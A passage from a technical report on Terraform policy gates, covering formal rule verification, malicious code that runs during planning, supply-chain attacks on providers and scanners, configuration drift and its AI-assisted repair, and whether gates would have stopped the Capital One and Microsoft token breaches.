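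In one example, a policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. A second policy lets everyone read the whole course folder but denies students the answers. Zelkova can show that the second policy allows too much, because the denial covers only students and a stranger can still read the answers. A text search for wildcards can't reliably show whether a policy allows too much, since a wildcard's effect depends on the policy's other statements. Zelkova took under 160 milliseconds to answer 99% of questions about real policies.

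Cedar is a newer Amazon language for deciding who may do what inside an application. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues designed it so that every valid policy translates into a form of logic that a solver can in principle always decide (*Cedar*, 2024). To catch vacuous rules, Cedar's validator reads a description of the application's users, objects and actions, and warns if a policy would be false for every kind of request. The check matters because, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error, so a faulty prohibition would have no effect.

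The translation into logic can contain mistakes, and a solver would then prove things about the wrong rule. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, found subtle bugs of this kind while developing Cedar's translator and used machine-checked proofs to remove them. A demonstration tool built on the result found possible authoring mistakes in three of eight sample applications.

### Why Rego is harder to analyse

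Rego can express more than Cedar or ControlsDSL, which makes it harder to reason about. Cutler and colleagues point out that Rego is based on Datalog, an older language for which equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every pair of Datalog programs, whether they always give the same answers. That result relies on rules that refer to themselves, which OPA rejects. But Rego also lets policies combine `not` with loops over lists of any length, which is enough to make equivalence undecidable in general. Some Rego functions also fetch data over the network during evaluation, and a solver can't determine the reply in advance.

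Some Rego rules can still be analysed despite these limits. The permissions rule needs only text comparisons and one loop, so someone could translate it by hand as above. A tool could also search all plans up to a fixed size, though finding no violation among plans with up to five resources wouldn't exclude a violation that needs six. A team that wants proofs for its most important rules may do better to write those in a smaller language and keep Rego for the rest.

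### What a proof leaves open

A solver checks only the properties that a rule's author thinks to specify. The corrected rule provably refuses every plan that changes a type beginning with `aws_iam_`, but an engineer can still make a storage bucket public with `aws_s3_bucket_policy`, which also controls access but has a different prefix. The sample rule in ControlsDSL has a similar gap. It compares each range only with `0.0.0.0/0`, so it accepts `0.0.0.0/1` and `128.0.0.0/1`, which together cover every IPv4 address. Its scenarios and tests are complete, but none of them reveals the gap. A solver would find it at once if asked to check whether the rule accepts any plan that admits addresses from outside the company's network.

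The program that enforces a rule can also be wrong. Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, list security products that let attackers in even though nobody had misconfigured the policy. One firewall's management page trusted a request field that an attacker could set. Their own system comes with a proof that the enforcement code accepts exactly the requests the policy allows, but they state that the proof doesn't make the policy itself secure.

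Finally, a proof about a plan holds for the real cloud resources only as far as the plan describes them. A solver can prove that the earlier public-address rule blocks every server whose plan sets `associate_public_ip_address` to true. The tutorial's plan gives no value for that field, so its server passes the gate and starts with a public address, even though the proof is correct.

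## Code that runs before the gate decides

The gate can't evaluate its rules until Terraform has produced a plan. To produce it, Terraform runs third-party programs on a machine that usually holds cloud keys. If one of those programs is malicious, it can steal the keys before there is a plan to check, so even a proven rule and an accurate plan can come too late to prevent the theft.

### What runs during planning

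Terraform downloads programs called providers and runs them on the machine that computes the plan, which may be an engineer's laptop or a runner (a machine that carries out pipeline jobs). A provider checks the real objects, but it can also do anything else that the machine's permissions allow.

Configuration files can start programs too, through data sources. A `data` block makes Terraform look up information, such as the identifier of the newest approved disk image, without creating anything. HashiCorp's *Query infrastructure data* explains that Terraform reads data sources during planning unless the lookup depends on a value that isn't known yet.

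The `external` data source, from an official HashiCorp provider, runs a program on the local machine and reads its output, whereas most data sources query a cloud service. HashiCorp offers it for services that have no provider of their own. The program receives all of Terraform's environment variables, which in pipelines often include cloud keys. According to Hubwiz's *External Data Source*, a copy of HashiCorp's documentation, the program is expected to have no observable side effects. Terraform doesn't enforce this.

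| Step | Code that can run | Latest check that can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Setup (`terraform init`) | By design, none from the configuration; Terraform only downloads providers and modules | A scan of the source files |
| Plan | Providers and most data sources | A scan of the source files and downloads |
| Apply | Providers, postponed data sources and provisioners | The gate on the plan |

Provisioners are commands that Terraform runs when it creates or destroys the resource they are attached to. A rule that checks the plan can stop them because they don't run until the apply.

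Suppose an attacker using an engineer's stolen account adds an `external` data source, which runs a program during planning, to a branch and asks to merge it. The pipeline immediately computes a plan so that reviewers can see the effect of the change, and this runs the program. A rule that forbids `external` then finds the data source in the plan's `configuration` section and rejects the change. The gate's log shows that it stopped the change, but the program may already have stolen the pipeline's keys.

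### HashiCorp's position

HashiCorp's *Security model* states that both plan and apply can execute arbitrary code with access to all the workspace's variables, configuration and state. Marking a variable as sensitive hides it in the web interface but not from that code. HCP Terraform lets administrators give a team permission to plan but not to apply, but HashiCorp warns that the two permissions are equivalent for security purposes. Withholding permission to apply only guards against accidents, so contractors with plan-only access can still obtain every credential in the workspace.

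HashiCorp says the service isn't designed to resist malicious changes to configuration files, malicious providers or modules, or deliberate attempts to bypass policies. It describes policy as code as guardrails, "not a security boundary". The service also doesn't check who wrote a commit. Any push to a connected repository starts a plan. A proposed merge does too, unless it comes from a fork (someone else's copy of the repository) or an administrator has switched such plans off.

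A 2023 flaw in Terraform versions 1.0.8 to 1.5.6 let a malicious configuration write arbitrary files during setup. HashiCorp fixed this as a vulnerability because users should be able to run setup safely and inspect the downloaded providers and modules before they plan. During plan and apply, however, Terraform treats the configuration as trusted and does not try to defend against it. HashiCorp's hosted service runs setup and planning together, so a person can't inspect the downloads in between, though Terraform policy can now run automatic checks at that point.

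This position is reasonable for a tool meant to run its users' code. But it means a gate on the plan protects mainly against honest mistakes, so a company worried about hostile code has to control what enters the planning step.

### The Coder registry incident

Coder sells software that builds development environments from Terraform templates, and runs a public registry of modules for those templates. On 31 August 2026, an attacker used a compromised key to Coder's account at Cloudflare, which routes the registry's traffic. Coder (2026) reports that part of the traffic went to a server the attacker controlled from 07:35 to 21:45 UTC. eSecurity Planet's *Coder Registry Compromise* (2026) explains that the attacker had added addresses to the pool of servers answering for the registry. As a result, some customers who requested modules from the registry's correct address received altered copies.

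The altered modules contained an `external` data source named `telemetry`, which ran a script when Terraform read it. The script searched for cloud keys, AI tool keys, pipeline credentials, SSH keys, and secrets in configuration files and terminal history. If a customer ran Terraform inside Coder's main server program, the script could also access the database password. The script sent what it found to a domain whose name resembled Coder's.

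The code ran only where Terraform fetched a module during those hours. According to Coder, this happened mostly when someone created a template or a new version of one. Creating a workspace, Coder's term for a single development environment, could also trigger a fetch if the customer had turned off module caching, which is on by default. The security company Wiz says workspaces built from an affected template were also exposed.

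Coder removed the attacker's addresses and cleared its cache the same day. It then released software updates that delete cached templates, and gave customers database queries to find affected ones. It also told them to search their logs for `data.external.telemetry` and for connections to the look-alike domain. Customers had to replace every credential the script could have reached, since updating the software doesn't cancel a stolen key. An outside firm later confirmed Coder's account of the scope, but Coder can't identify every affected deployment because important logs are on the attacker's servers.

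A gate on the plan would have run too late to protect these customers, however good its rules. A check that allows only modules from approved sources would have accepted the altered modules, because they came from Coder's real registry.

### Attacks on the scanners

Teams often add a static scanner to examine files before Terraform runs. But the scanner is also a program from outside the company, and pipelines often run it beside the same credentials. In 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP exploited this with two of the scanners described earlier, Trivy and KICS:

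| Date | Scanner | What the attackers changed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Trivy | Its components for GitHub Actions |
| 22 March | Trivy | Container images, with two malicious versions |
| 23 March | KICS | Its component for GitHub Actions |
| 22 April | KICS | Container images, code-editor extensions and a GitHub Actions component from the same company |

A GitHub Actions workflow usually names an outside component by a tag, such as a version number, and whoever controls the component can point an existing tag at different code. VPNCentral's *CanisterWorm is hitting Docker, Kubernetes, and Redis to spread and steal secrets* reports, citing GitHub's advisory, that the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 tags of one Trivy component and all seven tags of another. A pipeline that had used one of those tags for months would have received the attackers' code on its next run. The malicious container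 images had no matching release on GitHub, according to the security company SOCRadar, so anyone who checked for one could have noticed.

Trend Micro's *Analyzing TeamPCP’s Supply Chain Attacks* describes how one theft led to the next. The attackers used stolen GitHub access tokens to change the KICS component in March, and probably got into KICS again the same way in April. The April attack lasted about 83 minutes before monitoring at Docker, which hosts the images, flagged it, but Trend Micro advises treating any machine that fetched the affected images during a window of about three hours as fully compromised. The altered KICS collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, access tokens and the settings of AI coding tools during what looked like a normal scan. Within about a day, the attackers used stolen publishing tokens to release a malicious version of the password manager Bitwarden's command-line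 tool, and users downloaded that version about 334 times.

Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that the security firm Mandiant knew of more than 1,000 affected online-software environments by early April. Press estimates put the number of affected machines at about 500,000. Both figures include systems affected through Python packages that the group had also altered, so the share affected through the scanners is unknown.

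### The European Commission breach

The best-documented victim is the European Commission, whose public websites run on Amazon's cloud. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy. The Commission had received a compromised version of Trivy through normal software updates. The attackers obtained one of the Commission's Amazon keys on 19 March, the first day of the campaign.

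The key gave management rights over other Commission accounts. The attackers searched for more secrets the same day, and attached a new access key to an existing user to make themselves harder to detect. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts five days later, on 24 March. The Commission secured the stolen key and disabled the new ones on 25 March.

On 28 March a group called ShinyHunters published the stolen data, about 340 GB uncompressed. The data came from websites hosted for up to 71 clients, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. It included names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files of outgoing email. Most of the emails were automatic notifications, but bounced messages may contain what members of the public had written. CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had altered websites or moved into the Commission's other accounts.

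CERT-EU doesn't explain how the scanner got access to such a powerful key. Scanning files or images doesn't require one. If a pipeline runs the scanner in a separate job without cloud credentials, a compromised version can still read the source code but has no cloud key to steal. This is probably the easiest protection against a repeat, and it works even if no one detects the compromise.

### Checking files and dependencies before planning

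A gate can search the source files for `external` blocks and unfamiliar providers before it lets Terraform plan. This would stop the attacker using the stolen account in the earlier example. It would not have helped Coder's customers, because their own files contained only an ordinary reference to a module, and the `external` block was in the downloaded code. To catch that, the pipeline has to run setup, scan the downloaded modules, and plan with the same copies. If the planning job downloads the modules again, it may receive different ones, as could have happened in the Coder incident because only part of the traffic went to the attacker.

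Providers are harder to inspect because Terraform normally downloads them as compiled programs, which configuration scanners don't read. *Хакеры спрятали RAT в Terraform-провайдере и нацелились на программистов* (Antipov, 2026) describes two malicious providers that the security company Aikido found in the public Terraform Registry in September 2026. One was called `kreuzwenker/docker`, one letter different from `kreuzwerker/docker`, which has about 56 million downloads. The malicious code started only when two settings had particular values, so a trial run in a test environment might not have revealed it. The attack seems to have been small and targeted, since Aikido saw only 18 different computer names in the attackers' messages.

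An allowlist of providers blocks such a look-alike without anyone having to analyse it, because the misspelt name isn't on the list. The list should name individual providers, because approving HashiCorp as a publisher would also approve its `external` provider.

### Pinned versions

The strictest way to pin a dependency to one version is by its hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Terraform records the version and hashes of each provider in a lock file, so it can detect a provider that has been replaced since the team first installed it. Fee (2026), in *Malicious Terraform Providers*, points out that a matching hash proves only that the file is the one the publisher released. If a team installs `kreuzwenker/docker` by mistake, the lock file will keep the team on the malicious version.

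eSecurity Planet notes that the lock file also leaves out modules from remote registries. A Coder customer who had specified an exact module version could still have received the altered copy, because it had the same version number. A team can close this gap by keeping reviewed copies of modules in its own repository, but must then update them itself.

For GitHub Actions, CERT-EU recommends pinning each component to the full hash of a commit instead of a tag. A pipeline pinned to an older Trivy commit would not have followed the redirected tags. But *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers have exploited people's trust in commit hashes to disguise malicious commits. Pins also delay security fixes until somebody updates them, and a careless update can bring in the malicious version that the pin had kept out.

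Signatures show who released a file, but only while the publisher keeps its signing keys secret. Aikido's *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk* describes an attack on HashiCorp on 5 December 2026. Two of the company's automated accounts pushed malicious code to 12 repositories, and credentials were stolen from the pipelines of at least six, including those for the Amazon, Google and Azure providers. The stolen credentials appear to include the release-signing keys. Aikido had found no malicious release by 7 December. Anyone with those keys could validly sign a malicious provider, and a team would then be safe only while it stayed on a version whose hash it had recorded earlier.

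### Isolated runners and weaker credentials

The remaining defences limit what malicious code can reach once it runs. HCP Terraform creates a new virtual machine for each plan or apply and destroys it afterwards. This keeps malicious code from persisting into the next run or reading another customer's data. The code can still read everything in its own run and send it away within seconds.

Companies that need to reach private networks can run HashiCorp's agent program on their own machines. HashiCorp recommends separate groups of agents for sensitive workspaces, because code in one workspace could steal a shared agent's token or tamper with the environment that other workspaces use.

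A runner can also block connections to unknown destinations. The script in the Coder modules sent its findings to a newly created domain, which a runner limited to the company's cloud services and approved registries would have blocked. But the altered KICS could also create public GitHub repositories and store the stolen data there in encrypted form, and many pipelines can't block GitHub because they need it to work.

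Planning mostly involves reading, so a team can run it with read-only credentials and reserve stronger ones for the apply. HCP Terraform can generate temporary credentials for each operation, which expire when it ends. A temporary credential with broad powers is still dangerous, because a thief could use it to create a permanent one, much as the Commission's attackers created a new access key. A thief couldn't do this with a read-only credential. But the separation fails if someone also stores an administrator's key as an ordinary workspace variable, because plan and apply both receive all the variables.

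Read access alone can still expose secrets, because Terraform needs the state file to plan and state files may contain database passwords. Trend Micro describes another TeamPCP program, hidden in a Python package, that used any Amazon credentials it found to list and copy the secrets stored in the account. The planning role should therefore have no access to the secret store. Configurations that look up a password through a data source would then stop working until the team rewrote them.

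### Mercari's restrictions

Frank's *Terraform CI code execution restrictions* describes how the Japanese online marketplace Mercari combined several of these defences after attackers compromised Codecov, a tool in its pipelines, in 2021. Product teams write their own Terraform files in a shared repository, but the pipeline's instructions are in a separate repository with stricter access, so a team that edits its infrastructure can't also edit the pipeline.

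Mercari's security engineers review each Terraform provider before anyone may use it. The company downloads the approved providers in advance, checks them against known hashes and builds them into the pipeline's container image. A `terraform init` option then restricts Terraform to the providers in that image. This stops look-alike providers and approved versions that an attacker has replaced.

The restriction also applies to modules. If the image doesn't include the `external` provider, a module that needs it fails during setup, before any script can run. Modules like the altered ones from Coder's registry would have failed this way. An attacker could instead put the script in a provisioner, which is part of Terraform itself and needs no provider. Mercari has a Rego rule for this case that searches the whole plan, including modules, and blocks any provisioner before the apply.

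Some teams need provisioners, so Frank also gives a version of the rule with exceptions. This version accepts a command only if its text is fixed, and so visible in the plan, and both the text and the resource's address are on an approved list. Even a fixed command may run a script stored in the repository, and somebody could change that script without changing the command. Frank, like HashiCorp, calls such rules guard rails.

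Frank also recommends that a person approve each change before the pipeline plans it, and that the planning step have only read access. The approval delays every plan, including those that engineers run just to see what an edit would do. Reviewers would probably spot an unexpected `external` block, but Frank warns that an attacker could hide malicious code among hundreds of harmless lines in a provider. If Mercari's engineers approved such a provider, its hash would match on every run.

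## Changes that never pass through the gate

Even a well-protected pipeline checks only the changes that people send through it. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper set a stricter standard, called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For infrastructure, every change has to pass the check, whoever makes it and by whatever route. The principle also covers recovery and maintenance, when skipping a check is easiest to justify.

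A pipeline gate can't meet this standard alone. Yang, Guan and colleagues point out in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) that every management tool, including Terraform, ultimately sends requests to the cloud's API. The cloud carries out any request with valid credentials, but the gate checks only changes made through one of these tools.

### Routes around the pipeline

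*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes four ways to manage a cloud: direct requests to its interface, programs that send such requests, infrastructure as code, and the web console. Only infrastructure as code produces a plan that a gate can check. An engineer with write permission, or an AI agent with a command line and cloud keys, can use any of the other three.

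| Route | Example | What a later Terraform plan can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Web console | An engineer opens a port by hand | The open port, if Terraform manages that setting |
| Emergency script | A script moves servers to a larger size | The new size, if Terraform manages the servers |
| Automatic scaling | Amazon adds ten servers to a group | The group's new size |
| Other tools | A team uses CloudFormation, Amazon's own infrastructure-as-code tool | Nothing |
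| Resources older than the rules | A bucket from 2019 | The bucket, if it belongs to a configuration that somebody plans again |

Automatic scaling is usually the least worrying change that bypasses the gate, because the new servers copy a template that the gate may already have checked. Older resources are a bigger problem. Saltzer and Schroeder warn against relying on the remembered result of an earlier check, but that is the only kind of result available for a resource that last passed the gate a year ago. If the team has added a rule since then, somebody has to check the resource again.

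*State of DevSecOps* (2025), a report by the monitoring company Datadog, found that 59% of the organisations it studied on Amazon's cloud used Terraform, 57% used CloudFormation, and 80% used at least one infrastructure-as-code tool. At least 36% therefore used both, and a gate that checks only Terraform plans misses everything they deploy with CloudFormation.

At least 38% also made changes by hand through the console in production during March 2025. Datadog searched the cloud's activity logs for actions such as starting a server or adding a firewall rule. The true share is probably higher, because the count leaves out scripts and command-line tools. But one manual action in a month can be enough for an account to be counted, so the figure doesn't show what share of changes bypass the pipeline. Datadog (2024) also reported 38% a year earlier, over a 14-day period, so there is little sign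 of a decline.

Such changes cause drift, a difference between the declared infrastructure and what is running. Figures on drift itself come mainly from Firefly, which sells tools for managing it. Its 2024 survey found that two-thirds of organisations had measurable drift every week. In Firefly's *The State of IaC 2026* (2026), a third of respondents linked drift to a costly production incident, and nearly 20% had no process for detecting or correcting it. Firefly has a commercial interest in high numbers, and respondents may disagree about what counts as drift, so Datadog's logs are better evidence.

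### An emergency firewall change

Suppose a company's website fails at 2 a.m. The server's security group accepts only web traffic on port 443, so the on-call engineer can't log in from home. The engineer uses the web console to open port 22 to every address, repairs the server, and forgets to close the port.

This change produces no Terraform plan, so the gate never runs. The Terraform files still list only port 443, and a static scanner would pass them the next morning. A check that runs after the apply would also miss the change, because there was no apply.

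Terraform reads the group's real settings the next time somebody runs a plan. Whether it removes port 22 depends on how the team declared its firewall rules, as Clint Shryock explained in a forum thread, *Doco says security_group_rule resource and inline rules are not compatible* (2015). Rules written inside the group's block mean "these rules, and only these rules", so the next plan will remove port 22, even if a colleague is only changing a tag. Rules declared as separate resources mean "at least these rules", so Terraform confirms that its own rules exist but leaves the extra one in place, and the port can stay open for years.

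A gate may still find the port in the second case. The Chief I/O's *AWS Security Group Rules* shows that Terraform copies the group's real firewall rules into its state file, including ones that nobody declared, so those rules should also appear in the plan's entry for the unchanged group. The Rego rule on network traffic described earlier reads unchanged groups too, so it would probably block the colleague's plan. A rule that checks only the resources being changed would pass the plan.

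Reversing the change is the right result here, but if the engineer had opened a port that a payment partner now depends on, the colleague's routine apply would cut the partner off. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* notes that undoing a manual change can also mean replacing the whole resource.

To keep a manual change, somebody has to add it to the files. In an example from HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift*, an engineer creates a new firewall group from the command line, opens port 8080 to the internet, and attaches the group to a server. The engineer then writes a block for the group and runs `terraform import`, which links the block to the existing object. A gate can't check the change until the engineer writes that block. A rule against unusual public ports would then block the edit, but the port would already be open.

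The tutorial also covers `terraform apply -refresh-only`, which records the real settings in the state file but leaves the configuration files as they were. The next ordinary plan will therefore still propose reversing the change, though a team could easily think the command had adopted it.

Drift can also escape the plan altogether:

- Terraform doesn't detect objects it doesn't manage, such as a server created by hand, or software that somebody installs on a managed server.
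- An engineer can list a setting under `ignore_changes`. In HashiCorp's example, a server's disk image differs from the one in the file, and the plan still reports that the infrastructure is up to date.
- The option `-refresh=false` stops Terraform from reading the real settings. According to IBM, which owns HashiCorp, this is the only way to switch off the detection of outside changes. A pipeline that uses it to save time will plan from an old record.

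### Rebuilding a change from the cloud's logs

Yang and colleagues interviewed staff at a major cloud provider about why engineers bypass infrastructure code, and described three typical situations. During an incident, engineers need a fix immediately. When they tune performance, they may try many settings, and editing and deploying code for each trial is slow. When they debug a live system, they switch on extra logging or build temporary dashboards, which infrastructure code supports poorly. In each case the change may be valid, but it causes drift because nobody copies it back into the files.

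Their system, NSync, uses language models to do this copying. It starts from CloudTrail, Amazon's log of requests to its cloud, which also records changes to objects that Terraform doesn't manage. It works in four steps:

1. Discard requests that only read information, and failed attempts that somebody later repeated successfully.
2. Have a language model label each remaining request as a creation, deletion, update, attachment or detachment of particular resources. The 2 a.m. request is called `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress`, which sounds like a new permission but is an update to an existing group.
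3. Reduce the labels to their lasting effect. If somebody attached a disk to a server and then detached it, the two requests cancel out.
4. Have an AI agent edit the Terraform files until a read-only comparison shows no remaining difference from the live system.

The researchers tested NSync on 372 drift scenarios in five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. They took most scenarios from Amazon's own operating guides, and counted an edit as correct only if Terraform then had no changes left to make except importing new objects. The baseline was an agent with the same language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and general tools for editing files and running commands.

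| | Baseline | NSync |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the first attempt | 49% | 80% |
| Correct at least once in three attempts | 71% | 97% |

Terraform's ordinary plan caused part of the baseline's trouble because it treats the files as correct and lists the steps to undo the manual change. The baseline's solution was sometimes to apply the old files. NSync's comparison tool lists only the resources that drifted and where the files declare them. Without that tool, NSync's three-attempt score on one project fell from 98% to 60%.

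The first-attempt score is the better guide to everyday use, because a team has no answer key to show which of three attempts is right. The test may also be easier than real drift. The researchers introduced each change by deploying an altered Terraform configuration, so every scenario had a known solution in Terraform. But the model dates from early 2025, and current models would probably do better.

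NSync treats every change it finds as one to keep, and Yang and colleagues leave the choice between keeping and reversing changes to future work. NSync would therefore write the open port 22 into the files. This is useful if the edit then goes through the gate, because the gate can block it and a person can decide whether to keep it. If the team merged such edits automatically, without a gate, an intruder's change could become part of the declared infrastructure.

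### When the detection tools are wrong

A drift check can also fail because its own information is wrong. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks up a machine's address in a table and tests whether the machine responds. If the network has since reassigned that address to another device, that device responds, and an AI agent using the tool reports that the original machine is healthy.

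RIVA tries to avoid such errors by checking each property with different tools. One agent decides which properties to verify and interprets the results. A second agent devises and runs the checks, and must use a new method each time. The first agent cannot reach a conclusion until it has a set number of results. For the firewall in the example, one check could query the cloud for the group's rules and another could try to connect to port 22 from outside.

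The researchers used AIOpsLab, a set of fault-diagnosis tasks in small cloud applications, and made one tool at a time return empty results without an error. The table shows the share of tasks that each system completed:

| System | All tools working | Log tool broken | Metrics tool broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
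| RIVA, two checks | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gain with working tools seems to come from the second check, since two agents with one check did no better than a single agent. Abuzakuk and colleagues, however, attribute most of the gain to the division of labour between the agents. With three checks, RIVA failed completely because AIOpsLab doesn't offer enough ways to test the same property, so RIVA kept looking for a third until it ran out of steps.

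RIVA scored higher with a broken tool than with working ones, which suggests that differences of several points are partly noise. It also failed about half the tasks, and none of the tasks involved comparing Terraform files with a live system. The results support using a second method, but they don't show that RIVA can find real drift reliably. A second method helps only if the two fail independently. If both read the firewall through an account that lacks access to one region, both will miss an open port there.

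### Which remedies prevent and which only detect

| Remedy | Effect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove people's direct write access | Prevents | Changes by other automated tools, or by a thief with the pipeline's keys |
| Enforce rules at the cloud's own interface | Prevents | Requests that the rules don't cover, and resources that already exist |
| Check the live system on a schedule | Detects | Anything outside the check's view, and changes reversed between checks |
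| Log emergency access | Detects | Nothing, if the log is complete, but the change has already taken effect |

The first two remedies work best together. A company can give engineers read-only roles and let only the pipeline make changes, but an account's administrator could restore the old permissions. A service control policy prevents that, because it binds the administrator too. This statement reserves new inbound firewall rules for two roles:

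```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "ec2:AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotLike": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": [
        "arn:aws:iam::*:role/pipeline",
        "arn:aws:iam::*:role/emergency"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Amazon now refuses the 2 a.m. request from the engineer's usual role, whether it comes from the console or a script. A normal change has to go through the pipeline, where the gate can read the port and the address range. But the statement covers only one kind of request, so an engineer could still use a different command to attach an existing open group to the server, as HashiCorp's tutorial does. Service control policies also don't apply to an organisation's management account. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that 14% of organisations run servers in that account.

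Few companies seem to use this level to keep outsiders with stolen credentials away from data. Datadog found that 96% of organisations group their accounts in a way that allows policies at this level, but only 2.3% use service control policies to restrict access to trusted accounts and networks. More of them, 47%, set such limits on individual storage buckets. The 2.3% doesn't include service control policies for other purposes, such as the one above.

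Amazon's terminology can mislead, because its "proactive" controls are another pipeline gate. AWS's *How controls work* divides controls into preventive, detective and proactive ones. Preventive controls are policies on the accounts, and detective controls are AWS Config rules. Proactive controls check resources before CloudFormation creates them. AWS re:Post's *Preventive vs Proactive vs Detective Controls in AWS Control Tower* warns that they may not affect requests made through the console, and AWS's *Proactive controls* says the underlying mechanism can be set to warn users and let them continue.

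Kubernetes comes closer to complete mediation, at least for the kinds of object its rules cover, because Kyverno and Gatekeeper check requests at the Kubernetes API. Even requests from automatic scaling go through them, and a rule can depend on the object's settings as well as the requester's name. An administrator still has to choose whether the cluster admits or rejects requests when the checker doesn't respond. If it admits them, changes made during an outage of the checker go unchecked.

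Scheduled checks are necessary even with strict prevention, because a rule on new requests doesn't close a port that is already open. The difficulty is that these checks also find many harmless differences. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, introduced 62 changes into a test environment on Amazon's cloud, including 34 from automatic scaling and 8 that affected security. An ordinary Terraform plan found all 62. The tool tfdrift, which ranks changes by resource type and setting, cut the list to 17 but dropped one of the eight security changes, a new software version for a small program. The paper reports that tfdrift kept 94% of the security changes, but seven out of eight is 88%.

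In the same test, 80% of the Terraform workspaces couldn't be scanned at first because their variable files were missing. Once the tool could find those files, 15% still failed. A report that counts only the differences found would show no drift in those workspaces, so the team should treat a failed scan as an alert.

Emergency access must remain possible because the pipeline may be down during an outage. If the pipeline is working, overriding the gate is better than going around it, since the change then stays in the files. If it is down, the engineer can take on the `emergency` role in the policy above. The role should expire after an hour or so, alert the security team when used, and have no control over its own log. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that reliable records could sometimes replace prevention, but noted that a clever attacker can undo the records too.

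When the role expires, the engineer loses the permission, but port 22 stays open. The alert should therefore create a task for the next morning that lists the requests from the log. The task should stay open until somebody has reversed each change or put it through the gate.

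## Would rules have prevented known cloud breaches?

After a breach, people often point to one setting that would have stopped it and conclude that a rule should have checked that setting. For a gate to have stopped the breach, four conditions must all hold:

1. Somebody introduced the flaw through a change that the gate would have seen.
2. The plan, or the changed file, showed the flaw.
3. A reasonable rule written before the breach would have matched it.
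4. The organisation would have acted on the finding instead of waiving or ignoring it.

If each of the four conditions has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, all four hold only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Accounts of breaches usually describe the flaw much better than how it was introduced, so some of the verdicts below must remain undecided.

### Capital One

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied the personal information of 98 million Americans that the bank Capital One stored on Amazon's cloud. *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), the FBI's account to the court, describes how a misconfigured firewall let outside commands reach one of the bank's servers. The first of three commands obtained the credentials of a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role", the second used the role to list more than 700 folders and buckets, and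 the third copied files out of them.

A web application firewall (WAF) filters requests to a website. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) identifies Capital One's as the open-source program ModSecurity and reports that the attacker tricked it into relaying requests to the internal Amazon service that supplies a server's role credentials. The breach therefore depended on flaws in both the firewall's settings and the role's permissions, and a gate would have had very different chances of catching each.

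ModSecurity's settings normally sit in files on the server. A Terraform plan shows which disk image the server boots from, but not the files inside the image, so a rule that checks the plan probably could not have checked those settings. Few teams would have had a rule for the files themselves either. Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Penetration Testing the Capital One Breach* calls this arguably the first high-profile breach to use the technique.

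A gate would have had a better chance of catching the role, because the role's permissions appear in the plan if Terraform manages it. According to Krebs on Security, the role could read the files in every bucket. The common rule against roles that allow every action would not have caught it. A rule against roles that can read every bucket would have, and a careful team could have written that rule in 2018. But if the role's policy listed the 700 buckets by name, this rule would also have missed it, and the gate would have needed to know that an internet-facing server used the role.

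Some evidence suggests that narrower permissions would have helped. *USA v. Thompson* (Forrest and Sung, 2025), an appeal court ruling on the sentence, describes how Thompson scanned millions of Amazon addresses, took credentials from at least 200 organisations, and downloaded data where the credentials permitted it. At least 30 of the organisations lost data. Many of the others may have avoided this because the stolen credentials gave little read access, although some perhaps had nothing Thompson wanted.

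It is doubtful that Capital One would have enforced such a rule. The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined it $80 million. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings, faults the bank's handling of alerts. It also finds that internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses in the cloud systems, and that the board failed to hold managers accountable for some of the concerns the auditors did raise. The order doesn't mention the WAF role, so it doesn't show whether this flaw was among those concerns.

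Capital One had also developed a rules engine, Cloud Custodian. *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach* summarises a 2021 lawsuit in which customers allege that the bank and Amazon had presented Cloud Custodian as automatically checking servers and permissions against policy. If the allegation is right, the bank either lacked the necessary rule or didn't act on the rule's result.

### Microsoft's storage token

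In July 2020 a Microsoft researcher posted a link on GitHub for downloading AI models from an Azure storage account. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed string that gives access to anyone who has the link. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the token gave access to the entire account, including 38 terabytes of private files, and allowed visitors to read, overwrite and delete files. The private files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. The token expired in October 2021, and the next day somebody extended it to 2051. Wiz reported the token in June 2023, and Microsoft revoked it two days later.

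No infrastructure gate could have detected the creation of this token. The user's browser downloads the account's key and signs the token locally, so Azure records no event and creates no object that would appear in a plan. The storage account was private, so a rule against public storage would have passed it.

A rule could have made such tokens useless in advance by requiring every storage account to refuse anything signed with its key:

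```
deny contains msg if {
  some resource in input.resource_changes
  resource.type == "azurerm_storage_account"
  resource.change.actions != ["delete"]
  not resource.change.after.shared_access_key_enabled == false
  msg := sprintf("%v accepts tokens signed with its key", [resource.address])
}
```

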